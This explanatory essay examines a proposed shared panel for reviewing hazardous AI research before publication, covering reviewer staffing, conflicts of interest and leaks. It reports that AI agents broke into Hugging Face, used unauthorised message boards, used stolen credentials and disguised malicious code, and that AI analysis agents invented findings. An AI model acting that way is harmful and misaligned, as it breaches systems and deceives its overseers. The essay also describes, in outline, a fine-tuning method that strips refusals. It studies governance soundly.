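# Staffing, conflicts of interest and leaks in a shared panel for reviewing hazardous AI research

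## What would a shared hazard review panel do, and who has proposed one?

A shared hazard review panel, run jointly by several AI developers, would read their research manuscripts before publication and judge whether releasing them could cause serious harm. Biologists, nuclear physicists and computer-security researchers have long had customs for handling dangerous findings. AI researchers instead developed a strong habit of open publication, and a company that now wants to withhold a result usually makes that decision alone. Since 2019, a small number of researchers and non-profit groups have argued that outsiders should have some part in it.

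An *information hazard* is a risk of harm from spreading true information. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) describes three kinds that machine-learning research can create, loosely following a typology by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A product hazard is software that someone can use for harm as it stands, even with little skill. A data hazard is detailed material, such as code or a trained model, that helps people who have some skill but no research team. An attention hazard is simply the news that something is possible, which helps people who had not thought of it. The remedies can conflict. For example, silence about voice-cloning fraud keeps the idea from some criminals, but phone companies may need public alarm before they make caller numbers harder to fake.

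*Dual-use research* has legitimate purposes, but people can also use its results to cause harm. *Hazard review* assesses, before publication, whether a result can be released safely and in what form. The form matters because a team can release a paper, the code, the training data and the trained model separately, at different times and to different people. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms* that even a paper alone counts as a release. A well-funded reader could rebuild the model from a paper with enough detail, though they add that papers rarely contain that much.

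### Hazard review, peer review and model testing

Peer reviewers ask whether a result is correct, new and important. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, universities and civil-society groups, recommends in its white paper *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) that journals and conferences keep this job separate from judging risk. Peer reviewers could check that authors have thought seriously about consequences, much as they check that authors know the earlier literature. A separate group with wider expertise would then weigh the consequences and look for a safer way to publish. The white paper also warns this group against relying on the authors' own list of risks, since authors who expect to be penalised for candour will leave out the worst ones.

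Safety testers give a model tasks and record what it does. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed in July 2026 that an industry-funded standards body do this for the most capable models. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release, and the body would look for cyber, biological and deception risks. Hazard review doesn't require a model, because reviewers assess manuscripts. A manuscript may describe a training method that no product yet uses, and any developer who reads it can copy the method, whereas a tested model stays under its owner's control unless the owner publishes the weights.

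### One manuscript, from submission to appeal

Each proposal covers only some of the steps in the panel's procedure, so any full account has to combine several. Suppose a team at one *member lab* (an AI developer that has agreed to submit manuscripts to the panel) discovers that an hour of extra training on a few hundred examples makes a chatbot stop refusing requests, including requests for help with weapons or break-ins. The method also works on other companies' models. Those companies would want to know about it, and so would anyone who wants a chatbot without refusals.

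Researchers submit the manuscript with a statement about its risks. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues (2023), in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, drafted a questionnaire for such statements. It covers possible misuse, effects on the race between developers, and alternatives to full disclosure. They designed it for boards inside single companies, but a shared panel could use the same form. They also encourage researchers to contact the board early, even before a large training run, while its advice can still influence the project's direction.

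The next step is triage. Wasil and colleagues propose that reviewers read the abstract, skim the relevant parts and clear most papers without a full review. OpenAI's website listed 18 publications for 2022, and they guessed that at such rates a company's board would send only three to ten decisions to full review. Triage would catch the refusal paper, because the danger is clear from its abstract, but it would miss other hazards. Ovadya and Whittlestone describe two. One is a pair of papers that look innocent apart but enable serious misuse together. The other is a slow run of small advances in which no single paper crosses a threshold for concern. A shared panel has an advantage over a company's own board in spotting these hazards, because it sees work from several companies and could notice how papers combine. To do so, it needs a record of what it has read, kept in a *central store* of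 submitted manuscripts, reviews and decisions.

A chair then assigns reviewers. Liang and colleagues want at least three per case. A reviewer with a conflict of interest withdraws, which is called *recusal*. *Rival reviewers*, who work for a competitor of the authors or have a financial tie to one, are the awkward candidates. *Independent reviewers* have no current job at any member lab and no financial tie to one.

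For the deliberation, Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, offers a form in five parts:

- who could misuse the material, how, and at what scale;
- how plausible the misuse is, and how much harm to expect;
- whether redaction, aggregation or controlled access would reduce it;
- which level of disclosure to apply;
- the date or event at which someone will look at the decision again.

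With the refusal paper, the reviewers would probably agree quickly on the first part and then argue about the second, which is how much harm one more compliant chatbot adds if people can already download others. They could question the authors during the review, a practice that Liang and colleagues borrow from machine-learning conferences. Wasil and colleagues suggest a deadline, such as two weeks, so that review does not stall publication.

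Two panels with the same evidence about the refusal paper could reach opposite verdicts just because they place the burden of proof differently. In Navaie's proposal, the committee fills in the form to justify a restriction, and a missing part is itself a reason to refuse one, so a doubtful case ends in publication. Wasil and colleagues lean towards restriction. They stress that nobody can take back a published result, while a team that has held a result back can still publish it later.

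The panel can clear the manuscript for publication, ask for redactions, ask for a delay, restrict access to vetted readers, or advise the authors to withhold it. A delay may run to a fixed date or until some event, such as another team publishing the same thing. Navaie's scale of disclosure runs from full release through redaction and controlled access to delayed release. It doesn't include permanent secrecy, and every restriction carries a condition for reopening it. For the refusal paper, a likely outcome is redaction plus restricted access. The public version would report that the weakness exists and how widely it occurs, and only the safety teams at affected companies would get the training examples and settings. That would deal with most of the product and data hazard. The attention hazard would remain, because warning the public about the weakness would also alert people who might exploit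 it.

Authors who think the verdict is wrong can appeal. Under Navaie's procedure, a challenger may argue that the restriction is too broad or poorly supported, that the committee was not independent enough, or that the restriction is past its review date. A new committee then reviews the case, and at least half of its members must have had no part in the original decision.

### Who would review, and who would decide?

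Five proposals supply most of this machinery, though each of them is about something slightly different from a shared panel for manuscripts.

| Proposal | What goes to review | Who reviews | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019 | Research proposals and releases that may carry risk | Subject experts, perhaps for pay; no fixed membership | Left open |
| Partnership on AI, 2021 | Risky papers at journals and conferences; perhaps dual-use AI research more widely | Experts from several disciplines | The journal or conference; a wider body would only advise |
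| Liang and colleagues, 2022 | Outside researchers' requests for access to a company's model | At least three board members, including the developer | The developer |
| Wasil and colleagues, 2023 | A company's most important decisions about sharing papers and models | The company's own technical safety, governance and security staff, with outside help where useful | Each company chooses between binding and advisory |
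| Navaie, 2026 | Each decision to withhold part of a safety study | The lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert | The committee, subject to a second review |

Ovadya and Whittlestone say they are not arguing for any specific approach, but they want someone to fund institutions that evaluate risky research and vet the people who ask for access to it. They suspect that better procedures might make research more open, since organisations were already withholding results unilaterally. Partnership on AI only encourages the field to explore a counterpart to the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises on dual-use biology. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, which ran workshops with the Partnership in 2020, raised the idea of third-party expert panels in its *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020).

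The established review committees in science are mostly inside institutions. Jordan (2019), in *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee*, counted 11,913 registered boards for research on human subjects and 1,362 registered biosafety committees, and took the biosafety committee as the main pattern for AI. Wasil and colleagues likewise start with a board in each company and mention an outside organisation only as a later possibility. The advantages of an in-house board are that the reviewers understand the work and the manuscript stays inside the institution. But the reviewers' employer wants to publish, and Wasil and colleagues concede that a reviewer who objects to a paper the leadership is excited about may fear retaliation.

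Liang and colleagues at Stanford describe a dilemma in moving the board outside. If developers dominate the board, the public will not trust it, and they think the public would be right. If the board excludes developers, it may get less done and "could become untethered to reality". They ask for a pragmatic balance but do not suggest a ratio. The dilemma looks worse for hazard review than for the board they had in mind, whose reviewers would read a proposal of two or three pages from an outside researcher who wants access to a model. A hazard reviewer reads a company's unpublished methods in full, and the people best able to follow them often work for its competitors.

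None of the five proposals would let an outside panel stop a company from publishing. Liang and colleagues would let the developer overrule the board, and rely on the fact that everyone would see it happen. Even the biosecurity board only advises, and Partnership on AI notes that the board's best-known case, over H5N1 influenza, left open whether scientists would have followed its first recommendation. A *binding decision*, which the submitting firm must follow, appears in a different kind of scheme, closer to state control of nuclear secrets than to a panel of colleagues. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes compulsory submission to verification authorities, who would check before publication that the work is not restricted research.

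The proposals differ more on secrecy. Liang and colleagues would make proceedings transparent by default and require compelling reasons for confidentiality. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute wants a record of papers that reviewers rejected as too risky, with the subfield and the authors' affiliation. Navaie would name the committee members and publish a log entry for every restriction, giving the disclosure level, the review date and the categories of material withheld. Wasil and colleagues would keep unpublished findings in private time-stamped repositories so that authors can claim credit later. A public log makes it harder to use safety as a cover for ordinary commercial secrecy, and Navaie holds that it does so without defeating the restriction. That seems right for most papers but doubtful for a few, because an entry showing that a named lab has withheld training data on a named subject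 is itself a small attention hazard.

### Does such a panel exist?

As of December 2026, no cross-company panel appears to review AI manuscripts, although a private arrangement would leave little public trace. Individual companies do review their own work. The AI company Conjecture published its *Internal Infohazard Policy* in 2022, and Wasil and colleagues report that DeepMind had a committee that met every two weeks to discuss projects, papers and collaborations.

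The closest thing companies have to a shared panel is guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* draws on discussions among member firms and sorts the results of biological safety tests into three tiers of disclosure, with information hazards in mind. Each firm applies the tiers itself. The Forum also promotes the exchange of safety findings among developers and governments, which it describes as heavily dependent on trust. Neither activity includes a reviewer who reads unpublished manuscripts and gives a verdict on them.

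Google, OpenAI and Anthropic may create a larger institution. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch a standards body, without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They plan to call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, says it is modeled on FINRA, the private body that polices US stockbrokers. The idea goes back to Hassabis's proposal, so the body would test models. Hassabis had suggested a board with an independent majority, which is one answer to the Stanford dilemma. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* quotes the head of Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, accusing the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety.

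The US government's voluntary accord with AI companies also concerns models. After a meeting on 3 December, CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that the signatories had agreed to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by the end of the year. Some of these bodies could review manuscripts later, but none has announced that it will.

### Four design problems, with numbers

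A hypothetical panel illustrates the difficulties. Its seven member labs together submit 60 manuscripts a year. Each manuscript gets three reviewers, so the panel needs 180 reviews a year. The pool has 40 reviewers: 28 from member labs, four at each, and 12 independent. If the work is spread evenly, each person does 4.5 reviews a year, which is a light load.

For any given manuscript, four of the 40 people are the authors' colleagues and should stand aside, and 24 of the remaining 36 are rivals. If the chair draws three names at random from the 36, the chance that none is a rival is about 3 percent (12/36 × 11/35 × 10/34).

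Reviewers from rival labs may also benefit from what they read. In the refusal case, a reviewer at another lab learns before publication that the trick works on their own lab's models. The panel should want this to happen because it is useful for safety. But the reviewer may also learn how the authors train and test their systems, and will still know this when they return to work.

Theft is a separate worry. After five years the central store would hold 300 manuscripts, chosen because their authors thought they might be dangerous. The reviewers' completed forms would be stored with them, and a thief might find these more useful than the papers because each form explains who could misuse the work and how.

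The authors can also ignore the verdict, since the panel in this example only gives advice. Ovadya and Whittlestone point out that when some researchers agree to hold back, those who don't join in can take advantage. If a lab expects an outside competitor to publish the refusal trick next month, it would lose the credit by waiting, and the public would be safer for only about four weeks.

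## Who is qualified to review, and who employs them?

To judge the refusal paper, the panel would need to know how much the method adds to what AI developers can already do, how a criminal or a weapons-maker would use a chatbot that no longer refuses, and how much of the method has already been published. Hardly anyone knows all of this, so the reviewers need to have this knowledge collectively.

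The question about AI capability is the hardest for an outsider because it requires comparing a paper with the best current methods, including unpublished ones. Someone who has read every public paper might call the refusal trick new when three labs found it a year ago and fixed it. The same reader might clear a dull paper about making training more stable, while an engineer who runs large training jobs would see that it removes an expensive obstacle.

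Knowledge of attackers is mostly found outside AI companies. A virologist can tell whether frank answers about a pathogen would save someone months of work or only repeat a textbook without helping with the difficult laboratory steps. A security researcher can make the same judgment about break-ins. Finding out what is already public mainly takes patience, and a reviewer with no inside knowledge can do it well if they know where people in the field post.

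### Why the labs know most about capability

Companies build nearly all leading models. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of a yearly report on AI, attributes 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 to industry and one to academia. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba made 42 of them. The research group Epoch AI picks the models by hand, so the list isn't complete, but a different selection probably wouldn't close such a wide gap.

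This would matter less if the companies described how they did it. Developers released 80 of the 95 models without the training code and only four with fully open code, whereas in 2020 the two groups were about the same size. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times of several of their largest models. As a result, outsiders mostly can't keep up by reading anymore.

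There is some evidence on the other side. According to Stanford HAI, academics wrote 68 percent of AI publications in 2024 and industry wrote under 12 percent, and industry's count among each year's 100 most-cited papers fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. Universities clearly have plenty of people who understand machine learning. But industry's share of notable models kept growing, so it seems more likely that labs are publishing less of their best work than that they know less. The citation figures are also rough. The count of six must leave out some joint work, because Google alone appears on seven of the top papers for 2024.

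New researchers also tend to go to companies. Stanford HAI's *Education* (2026) reports on 442 people who finished an AI doctorate in the United States or Canada in 2024 and took a job in industry, academia or government. Of these, 288 went to industry, 145 to academia and nine to government. Industry's share was 65 percent, down from a peak of 77 percent in 2022, and the number who went into academia nearly doubled over those two years. Stanford HAI treats this as evidence against the idea of a brain drain, though it still mentions industry's "lucrative salaries" as part of what graduates choose. The shift helps the panel only a little. It adds competent readers to the universities, but a new professor who has never worked on a frontier model doesn't know which results the labs already have.

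### Reviewers from outside the labs

The panel in the running example has 12 independent reviewers, and universities are the obvious place to find them. The United States and Canada had more than 6,600 faculty members in computing and information science in 2024–25, according to Stanford HAI, and many of them could follow almost any manuscript on machine learning.

Their ties to companies are harder to sort out. Partnership on AI notes that academics commonly hold posts at both a university and a technology company, and it reports concern about how company money affects research priorities. A professor with a part-time job at one member lab is a rival when reviewing papers from the other six. The same is probably true of a professor whose students are funded by that lab's grant. Partnership on AI suggests that authors should disclose their funding and any edits their employer made to a paper.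 A panel could ask its reviewers to disclose their funding too, which would shorten the list of 6,600.

Academics are also short of time. In 2021 Partnership on AI called the AI peer review system "already stretched thin" and pointed out that researchers have more to gain from writing papers than from reviewing them. It proposed a database of experts from AI, ethics and other relevant fields whom journals or research teams could consult about the consequences of research. It acknowledged that the proposal's weak point is money. Reviewers generally work unpaid because reviewing is considered part of a researcher's job, but an expert outside a university or company may have no employer to pay for the hours.

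A database of reviewers would save a chair a lot of searching, particularly if each entry listed the person's employers, grants and shareholdings. It wouldn't give reviewers more time or remove their conflicts of interest. The panel could pay reviewers itself, although a fee from a fund that seven labs pay into is technically a financial tie to all seven. That still seems much better than a fee from the company whose paper is under review, because no single lab could stop the payments after a verdict it disliked.

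Researchers seem to accept the idea of review. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 524 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 59 percent supported review before publication for work with some chance of causing harm. The survey dates from 2019, only 17 percent of those invited took part, and supporting review does not imply being willing to do it.

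Domain specialists, such as virologists and security researchers, supply the knowledge of attackers that computer scientists usually lack. They probably also have fewer ties to AI labs, unless a lab has hired them to test its models. But they are the most exposed to the problem of unpaid work, and they can't judge novelty in AI. A virologist who reads the refusal paper could say how useful a compliant chatbot would be to an attacker, but would have to rely on someone else to judge whether the method is new.

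Government institutes avoid the commercial conflict. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both test AI models, and their staff don't compete with the authors for customers. They can also ask their countries' security agencies about attackers. Recruitment looks difficult, because only nine of the new doctorates in 2024 took government jobs in the United States and Canada. A government might also use dangerous research itself, since an agency that breaks into foreign networks might be glad to read about a new attack before anyone has fixed the weakness.

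Researchers may be wary for that reason. In a survey by Zhang and colleagues, respondents rated how much they trusted various institutions to act in the public interest, on a scale from 0 to 3. Scientific associations and intergovernmental research organisations scored above 2. Governments scored relatively low, and respondents working in the United States gave the US military 0.73. Nationality is another difficulty. It is hard to imagine Alibaba, which made 11 of the notable models of 2025, sending unpublished work to an American agency, or OpenAI sending its own to a Chinese one.

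People who have left the labs are the only independent reviewers likely to know unpublished methods firsthand. Someone who left last month knows what the labs can do, but may still own shares in their old employer, which makes them a rival reviewer whatever their present job. A confidentiality agreement may also stop them from explaining why a supposedly new result is old. Someone who left three years ago and sold their shares avoids most of these problems, but their knowledge is out of date, and they can't easily update it because the labs publish so little about their largest models.

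### METR and Redwood inside OpenAI

Outside evaluators are organisations that test or investigate AI systems but don't build frontier models. Staff from two of them have read sensitive material inside a lab under terms that are now public. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in two staff members of METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) lists what the three could see, what they could ask and what they could publish.

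An agreement with OpenAI on 29 July limited the investigators to seven questions. Six resembled questions that METR had already proposed in public. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI also set the period they could examine, from 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI says its agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May and kept compromising its systems after 13 July, but the investigators could not examine either. They also could not investigate how the behaviour arose in training or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work.

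The investigators were first due to spend two days on OpenAI's premises, but they spent six over three visits. On the first two visits they worked from about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI gave them a much broader set, and they ended with about 1,300. Wijk and colleagues write that each return visit substantially deepened their understanding and led them to revise the report. A panel's reviewers need a right to ask for more material, because a reviewer who sees only what the authors chose to send may not realise what is missing.

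The investigators also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. These conversations mattered because outsiders can misread material that insiders find obvious. For two visits, the investigators thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, and on the third they learned that it was an agent's name.

The three investigators could not run the main model involved in the attack, which OpenAI said its own researchers could not use either, and they could not search OpenAI's infrastructure directly. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks a thorough investigation requires: running all the models involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data. Of these, the investigators interviewed staff and had most of the transcripts.

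METR does not take payment for such assessments, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, which the investigators estimated was worth about $400,000.

OpenAI had agreed that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could remove any other nonpublic information from the published report. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning word for word. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They also made changes in response to OpenAI's comments on emphasis and tone. In return, the report opens with a statement that, apart from removals noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. A shared panel could include a similar statement to tell readers whether the reviewers think the missing material matters. OpenAI also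 wrote its own account, which the investigators did not see in advance. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, it came out on the same day as theirs.

The three acknowledge in a footnote that METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and that they knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders after an accident. They write that this affected judgement calls in the drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. A declaration of financial interests would not reveal this kind of dependence, because an evaluator who has no job at a lab and takes no fee from one can still need the lab's goodwill to be invited back.

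A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms for access". The commenter wanted outsiders to have editorial independence and the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates accidents. The complaint about the terms seems fair, although OpenAI twice invited the investigators back for more than it had first planned.

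A shared panel could remove part of this dependence. All member labs would accept the same terms in advance, and the chair would choose the reviewers, so an evaluator would not have to bargain with the company whose work it would judge. Evaluators would suit the job quite well, since they study frontier models closely and have some experience of what labs don't publish. But there aren't many of them, and the labs will want the same people to test models and investigate accidents.

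### AI systems as reviewers

The same investigation also served as a trial of using AI systems to read sensitive material. Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens (pieces of words), so the investigators gave much of the reading to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. Wijk and colleagues say the work would have been completely infeasible in the time available without the agents.

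The investigators also call the agents "often-unreliable". One agent missed a large amount of data when it made a figure, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described how an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent label, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators found that the model often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. That would be a serious fault in a hazard reviewer, who has to read an author's account of the risks sceptically. They think a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors.

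The model had something like a conflict of interest, because it belonged to the company under investigation and about 5 percent of the agents in the attack were copies of it. The investigators found no deliberate deception in its analysis, but they are not confident that they would have noticed it.

An AI system's claims about a manuscript are far easier to check than its claims about a thousand long transcripts. A manuscript may run to 30 pages, and a person can check the claims in an afternoon. AI reviewers therefore look useful for searching the public literature and for comparing each new paper with those already in the central store, where a human can verify any match. They look much less suitable for making the final judgement. The choice of model also matters, because companies make nearly all the good ones. If the panel used a member lab's model through that lab's own service, it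 would be sending a competitor's unpublished manuscript to the lab's computers. It could instead run an open-weight model on its own machines and accept any loss of quality.

### Hours or expertise?

The hypothetical panel's workload is small. At an assumed ten hours each, its 180 reviews a year would take 1,800 hours, or about one full-time post. Split among all 40 reviewers, that is 45 hours a year each. If the 12 independent reviewers did everything, each would write 15 reviews a year, taking 150 hours, or nearly four working weeks. That is too much to ask as a favour but reasonable as paid work. At an assumed $200 an hour, a year's reviewing would cost $360,000, less than the value of the computing that METR and Redwood used in six days at OpenAI. A non-profit may well be unable to match industry pay to hire these people full-time, but a panel with seven wealthy members should be able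 to pay for a few weeks of their time.

The workload could grow sharply if AI systems start writing the manuscripts. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by one of its unreleased models. Three ten-hour reviews of each would take about 21,700 hours, or a year of full-time work for 12 people. The 12 independent reviewers would have to give up their other jobs. Meeting the two-week deadline that Wasil and colleagues suggest would take about 270 people working full time.

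Most pure mathematics has no obvious harmful use, so nobody would review all 722 in full. Suppose a triage reader spends 15 minutes on each and sends one in 20 to full review. Triage then takes about 180 hours and the 36 full reviews take 1,080, which together is less than the panel's normal year. But the saving depends on a triage reader who can recognise a dangerous result in 15 minutes, and far more papers would need full review in a batch of 722 safety papers about defeating refusals.

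At the present pace, scarce expertise looks like the tighter limit. Suppose four of the 12 independent reviewers have worked on large training runs recently enough to judge what is new, and the chair wants one of them on every case. Each would handle 15 manuscripts a year, which is manageable. If only one reviewer had this experience, that person could still cover all 60 manuscripts in 600 hours, a third of a full-time post. But no other independent reviewer could then tell when that person was wrong, and the panel would be left guessing about capability if that person fell ill or had an undisclosed shareholding. The reviewers best placed to check the judgement are the 24 in the pool who work for the authors' competitors, because their knowledge is up to date.

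## What can a reviewer gain from a rival's manuscript?

Rival reviewers are useful to the panel because their knowledge is up to date, but that knowledge also lets them use what they read in their own work. An engineer at a competing lab who reviews the refusal paper may learn something that changes that lab's next experiment, whereas a virologist would simply learn something about chatbots.

### Four ways to profit

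The most obvious gain is a method to copy. The refusal paper contains the training examples, the settings and probably the software for counting refusals. A reviewer who took these back to their own lab would save it the weeks of work that went into them.

A reviewer can also gain from learning that an approach works or fails, even without the details. Suppose the reviewer's lab is considering four training recipes and believes that exactly one works. Each test costs $2 million and takes two months. If the lab tests them in random order, it will need 2.5 tests on average to find the right one. If the manuscript names the recipe that works, the lab needs only one test to confirm it, which saves $3 million and three months on average. If the manuscript reports only that one recipe failed, the lab needs two tests on average to find the right one among the other three, which saves $1 million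 and one month. Authors may mention such failures in an appendix without thinking of them as secrets.

Manuscripts can also reveal a competitor's plans. A reviewer may see which problems the competitor's best people are working on, roughly how much computing power they have, and when they hope to publish. The reviewer's lab could then rush out an announcement or drop a project on which it was about to be beaten. This information is out of date within months, but a lab can act on it without leaving a trace in a product.

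Finally, a reviewer can delay a competitor by calling its work dangerous. A hostile reviewer in ordinary peer review has to find fault with the science, but a hazard reviewer only has to argue that somebody could misuse the result, which is true of much research. Navaie's form makes this harder because the reviewer has to say who would misuse the work and on what scale. People tied to one maker of boiler parts used the same tactic in the Hydrolevel case, when they turned an engineering society's safety advice against a competitor.

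Hazard review also makes a reviewer's head start last longer. In ordinary peer review, it ends when the paper is published. If the panel restricts the refusal paper, its training settings are never published, and the reviewers remain among the few outsiders who know them. Reviewers therefore gain most from the manuscripts that the panel holds back. A rival reviewer who argues for restriction is also arguing to keep their own lab's advantage.

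### What a confidentiality agreement covers

Having every reviewer sign a promise not to disclose or use what they read should work fairly well against copying, because copied material often keeps marks of its origin. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a law firm's analysis, describes two cases of this kind. A court let the software company Autodesk's claims against a competitor proceed because the competitor's product had the same oddities and bugs. The self-driving company WeRide won a preliminary injunction against a firm that its former chief executive had founded. The firm had demonstrated advanced driving abilities ten weeks after a former employee's last day at WeRide, and WeRide's expert testified that nobody could have developed them independently in that time.

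The agreement protects results much less, because a reviewer can't unlearn them. Suppose a colleague proposes a recipe that the reviewer knows has failed elsewhere, and the reviewer says it doesn't look promising. The reviewer hasn't shared any files and may honestly believe the judgement is their own. The only consequence is that the lab doesn't run an experiment, which it could have skipped for many other reasons.

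Even when a lab builds something with knowledge from a rival's manuscript, outsiders will struggle to prove it. Beck Reed Riden point out that AI companies constantly release new capabilities, so an advance that came from stolen information looks much like one that came from honest work. An investigator would probably need the lab's internal records to tell them apart.

California law does not fill the gap, and several leading labs have their headquarters there. Some American states accept an argument called inevitable disclosure, which holds that a person who knows a former employer's secrets will end up using them in a similar job. Mondaq's *XAI V. OpenAI* (2026) explains that California rejects this argument. A company there has to show that someone acquired, disclosed or used the secret by improper means, and possession alone isn't enough. These rules developed for employees who change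 jobs, but a reviewer who returns to their own lab knowing a competitor's result is in much the same position. The manuscript's authors could sue for breach of the confidentiality agreement instead, but they would still need evidence that the reviewer had used the result.

### Cistron v. Immunex

A biotechnology lawsuit of the 1990s shows how unusual the evidence has to be. The Seattle Times' *Immunex Case Could Shake Up Peer-Review Process* (1996) described both sides' positions from their court filings. Cistron Biotechnology, a New Jersey company, had submitted a paper to *Nature* about the gene for interleukin-1, a protein that helps regulate the immune system. Cistron alleged that in 1984 *Nature* asked Steven Gillis, then head of research at its Seattle competitor Immunex, to review the paper. It also alleged that he took the gene sequence from the manuscript and used it to apply for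 a patent.

According to BioWorld, the scientists who licensed their work to Cistron applied for a patent in May 1984 and received it in August 1988, and Immunex received its own in June 1992. On 28 September 1993 the companies sued each other, Cistron in New Jersey and Immunex in Seattle.

Cistron's best evidence was seven errors that its scientists had made when they recorded the sequence, all of which also appeared in the sequence that Immunex sent to the patent office. Cistron called them "fingerprints", and scientists on both sides agreed that coincidence was unlikely. Immunex admitted that its application contained Cistron's sequence but blamed a clerical error and denied misappropriating anything.

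Judging by the court filings, Immunex had several other defences. It would argue that the rules of peer review were too ambiguous to create a duty of confidentiality, and that Cistron had given up protection anyway by sending the paper out for review. Cistron had also shown the sequence on a screen for several seconds at scientific conferences. Immunex also maintained that it had discovered something different. Thomas Hopp's *The Interleukin 1 Genes*, a short account by the scientist who led the Immunex team, concedes that Cistron filed first but says that Cistron's sequence did not represent the active form of the protein.

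BioCentury's *Cistron, Immunex cancer news* (1996) reported that in January 1996 the court refused to dismiss the trade-secret claim before trial. In April the court threw out Cistron's claims of fraud and racketeering and its request to have its scientists named as co-inventors on the Immunex patent. It let Immunex's counterclaim for unfair competition go ahead. Cistron sought $100 million. The companies settled late that year, so no court decided whether a reviewer owes the authors confidentiality. Hopp writes that Immunex gave up developing interleukin-1 commercially and handed its patent to Cistron. He attributes this to Immunex's interest in other projects rather than the strength of Cistron's claims, but he is the inventor named on the patent and so not a neutral source.

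A panel can easily deal with the ambiguity that Immunex meant to rely on by having every reviewer sign a written agreement, but misuse would still be hard to prove. Cistron's sequence contained seven mistakes, and a competitor had filed the same sequence with a government office, yet the settlement came 12 years after the alleged review. If the dispute had been about a hint that some approach was promising, Cistron would have had nothing to compare.

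### The HackerOne insider

HackerOne runs a service through which security researchers report flaws in companies' software and collect rewards. In 2022 a HackerOne employee whose job was to sort incoming reports resubmitted some of them to the same companies under an alias, hoping for a second reward. The Hacker News (2022) reported that the employee had access to the reports from 4 April to 23 June.

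On 22 June, a customer told HackerOne about a suspicious report that had come from outside the platform. Slashdot's *How Bug Bounty Platform HackerOne Handled Its Own 'Internal Threat' Actor* quotes HackerOne as saying the report used "intimidating language". The report resembled one the customer already had. The resemblance alone proved little, because researchers commonly find the same flaw independently, and HackerOne first thought it was an ordinary duplicate. But the customer doubted this, according to The Stack, and HackerOne began to investigate.

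HackerOne then used its access logs to trace the reports to the employee, and cut off the employee's access in under 24 hours. The employee had contacted seven customers. HackerOne fired the employee on 30 June and published its account the next day.

The case is good evidence that records of who opened which file can identify a culprit within a day, but much weaker evidence that anyone would notice misuse in the first place. The employee drew attention by trying to sell information to people who already had it, and by writing to them in a threatening tone. Misuse would be harder to notice if a rival reviewer quietly changed their lab's research plan, because they would not have to contact anyone. The same risk arises when a company shares details of security flaws with outsiders, as Microsoft does with security firms in its partner programme.

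### How often does it happen?

In *Views on the peer review system of biomedical journals*, one of several surveys that have asked researchers about misconduct by reviewers, 1,340 academics said how often they had experienced a breach of confidentiality by a reviewer. About one in ten answered "sometimes" or more often. The figure was 18 percent among people who both treat patients and do research, 11 percent among basic scientists and 6 percent among clinicians. Clinicians were also the most likely to say that reviewers rarely used information from a paper after it was rejected.

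In *Researchers' perceptions of research misbehaviours*, natural scientists in Amsterdam described how a reviewer or editor can steal an idea from a manuscript. The reviewer or editor holds up the paper and quickly publishes the idea, or rejects the paper, which also delays it, and publishes the idea somewhere else.

These answers don't prove that reviewers took anything. Authors usually don't know who reviewed their paper, so they infer theft when similar work appears, but two teams often reach the same result independently. In a small survey reported in *On the Lack of Consensus over the Meaning of Openness*, six researchers said that someone had beaten them to publication, and four of those cases involved teams working independently on the same research. One person described deliberate theft, but suspected people who had seen a poster at a closed meeting. The answers can also undercount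 theft, because authors don't report thefts they haven't noticed.

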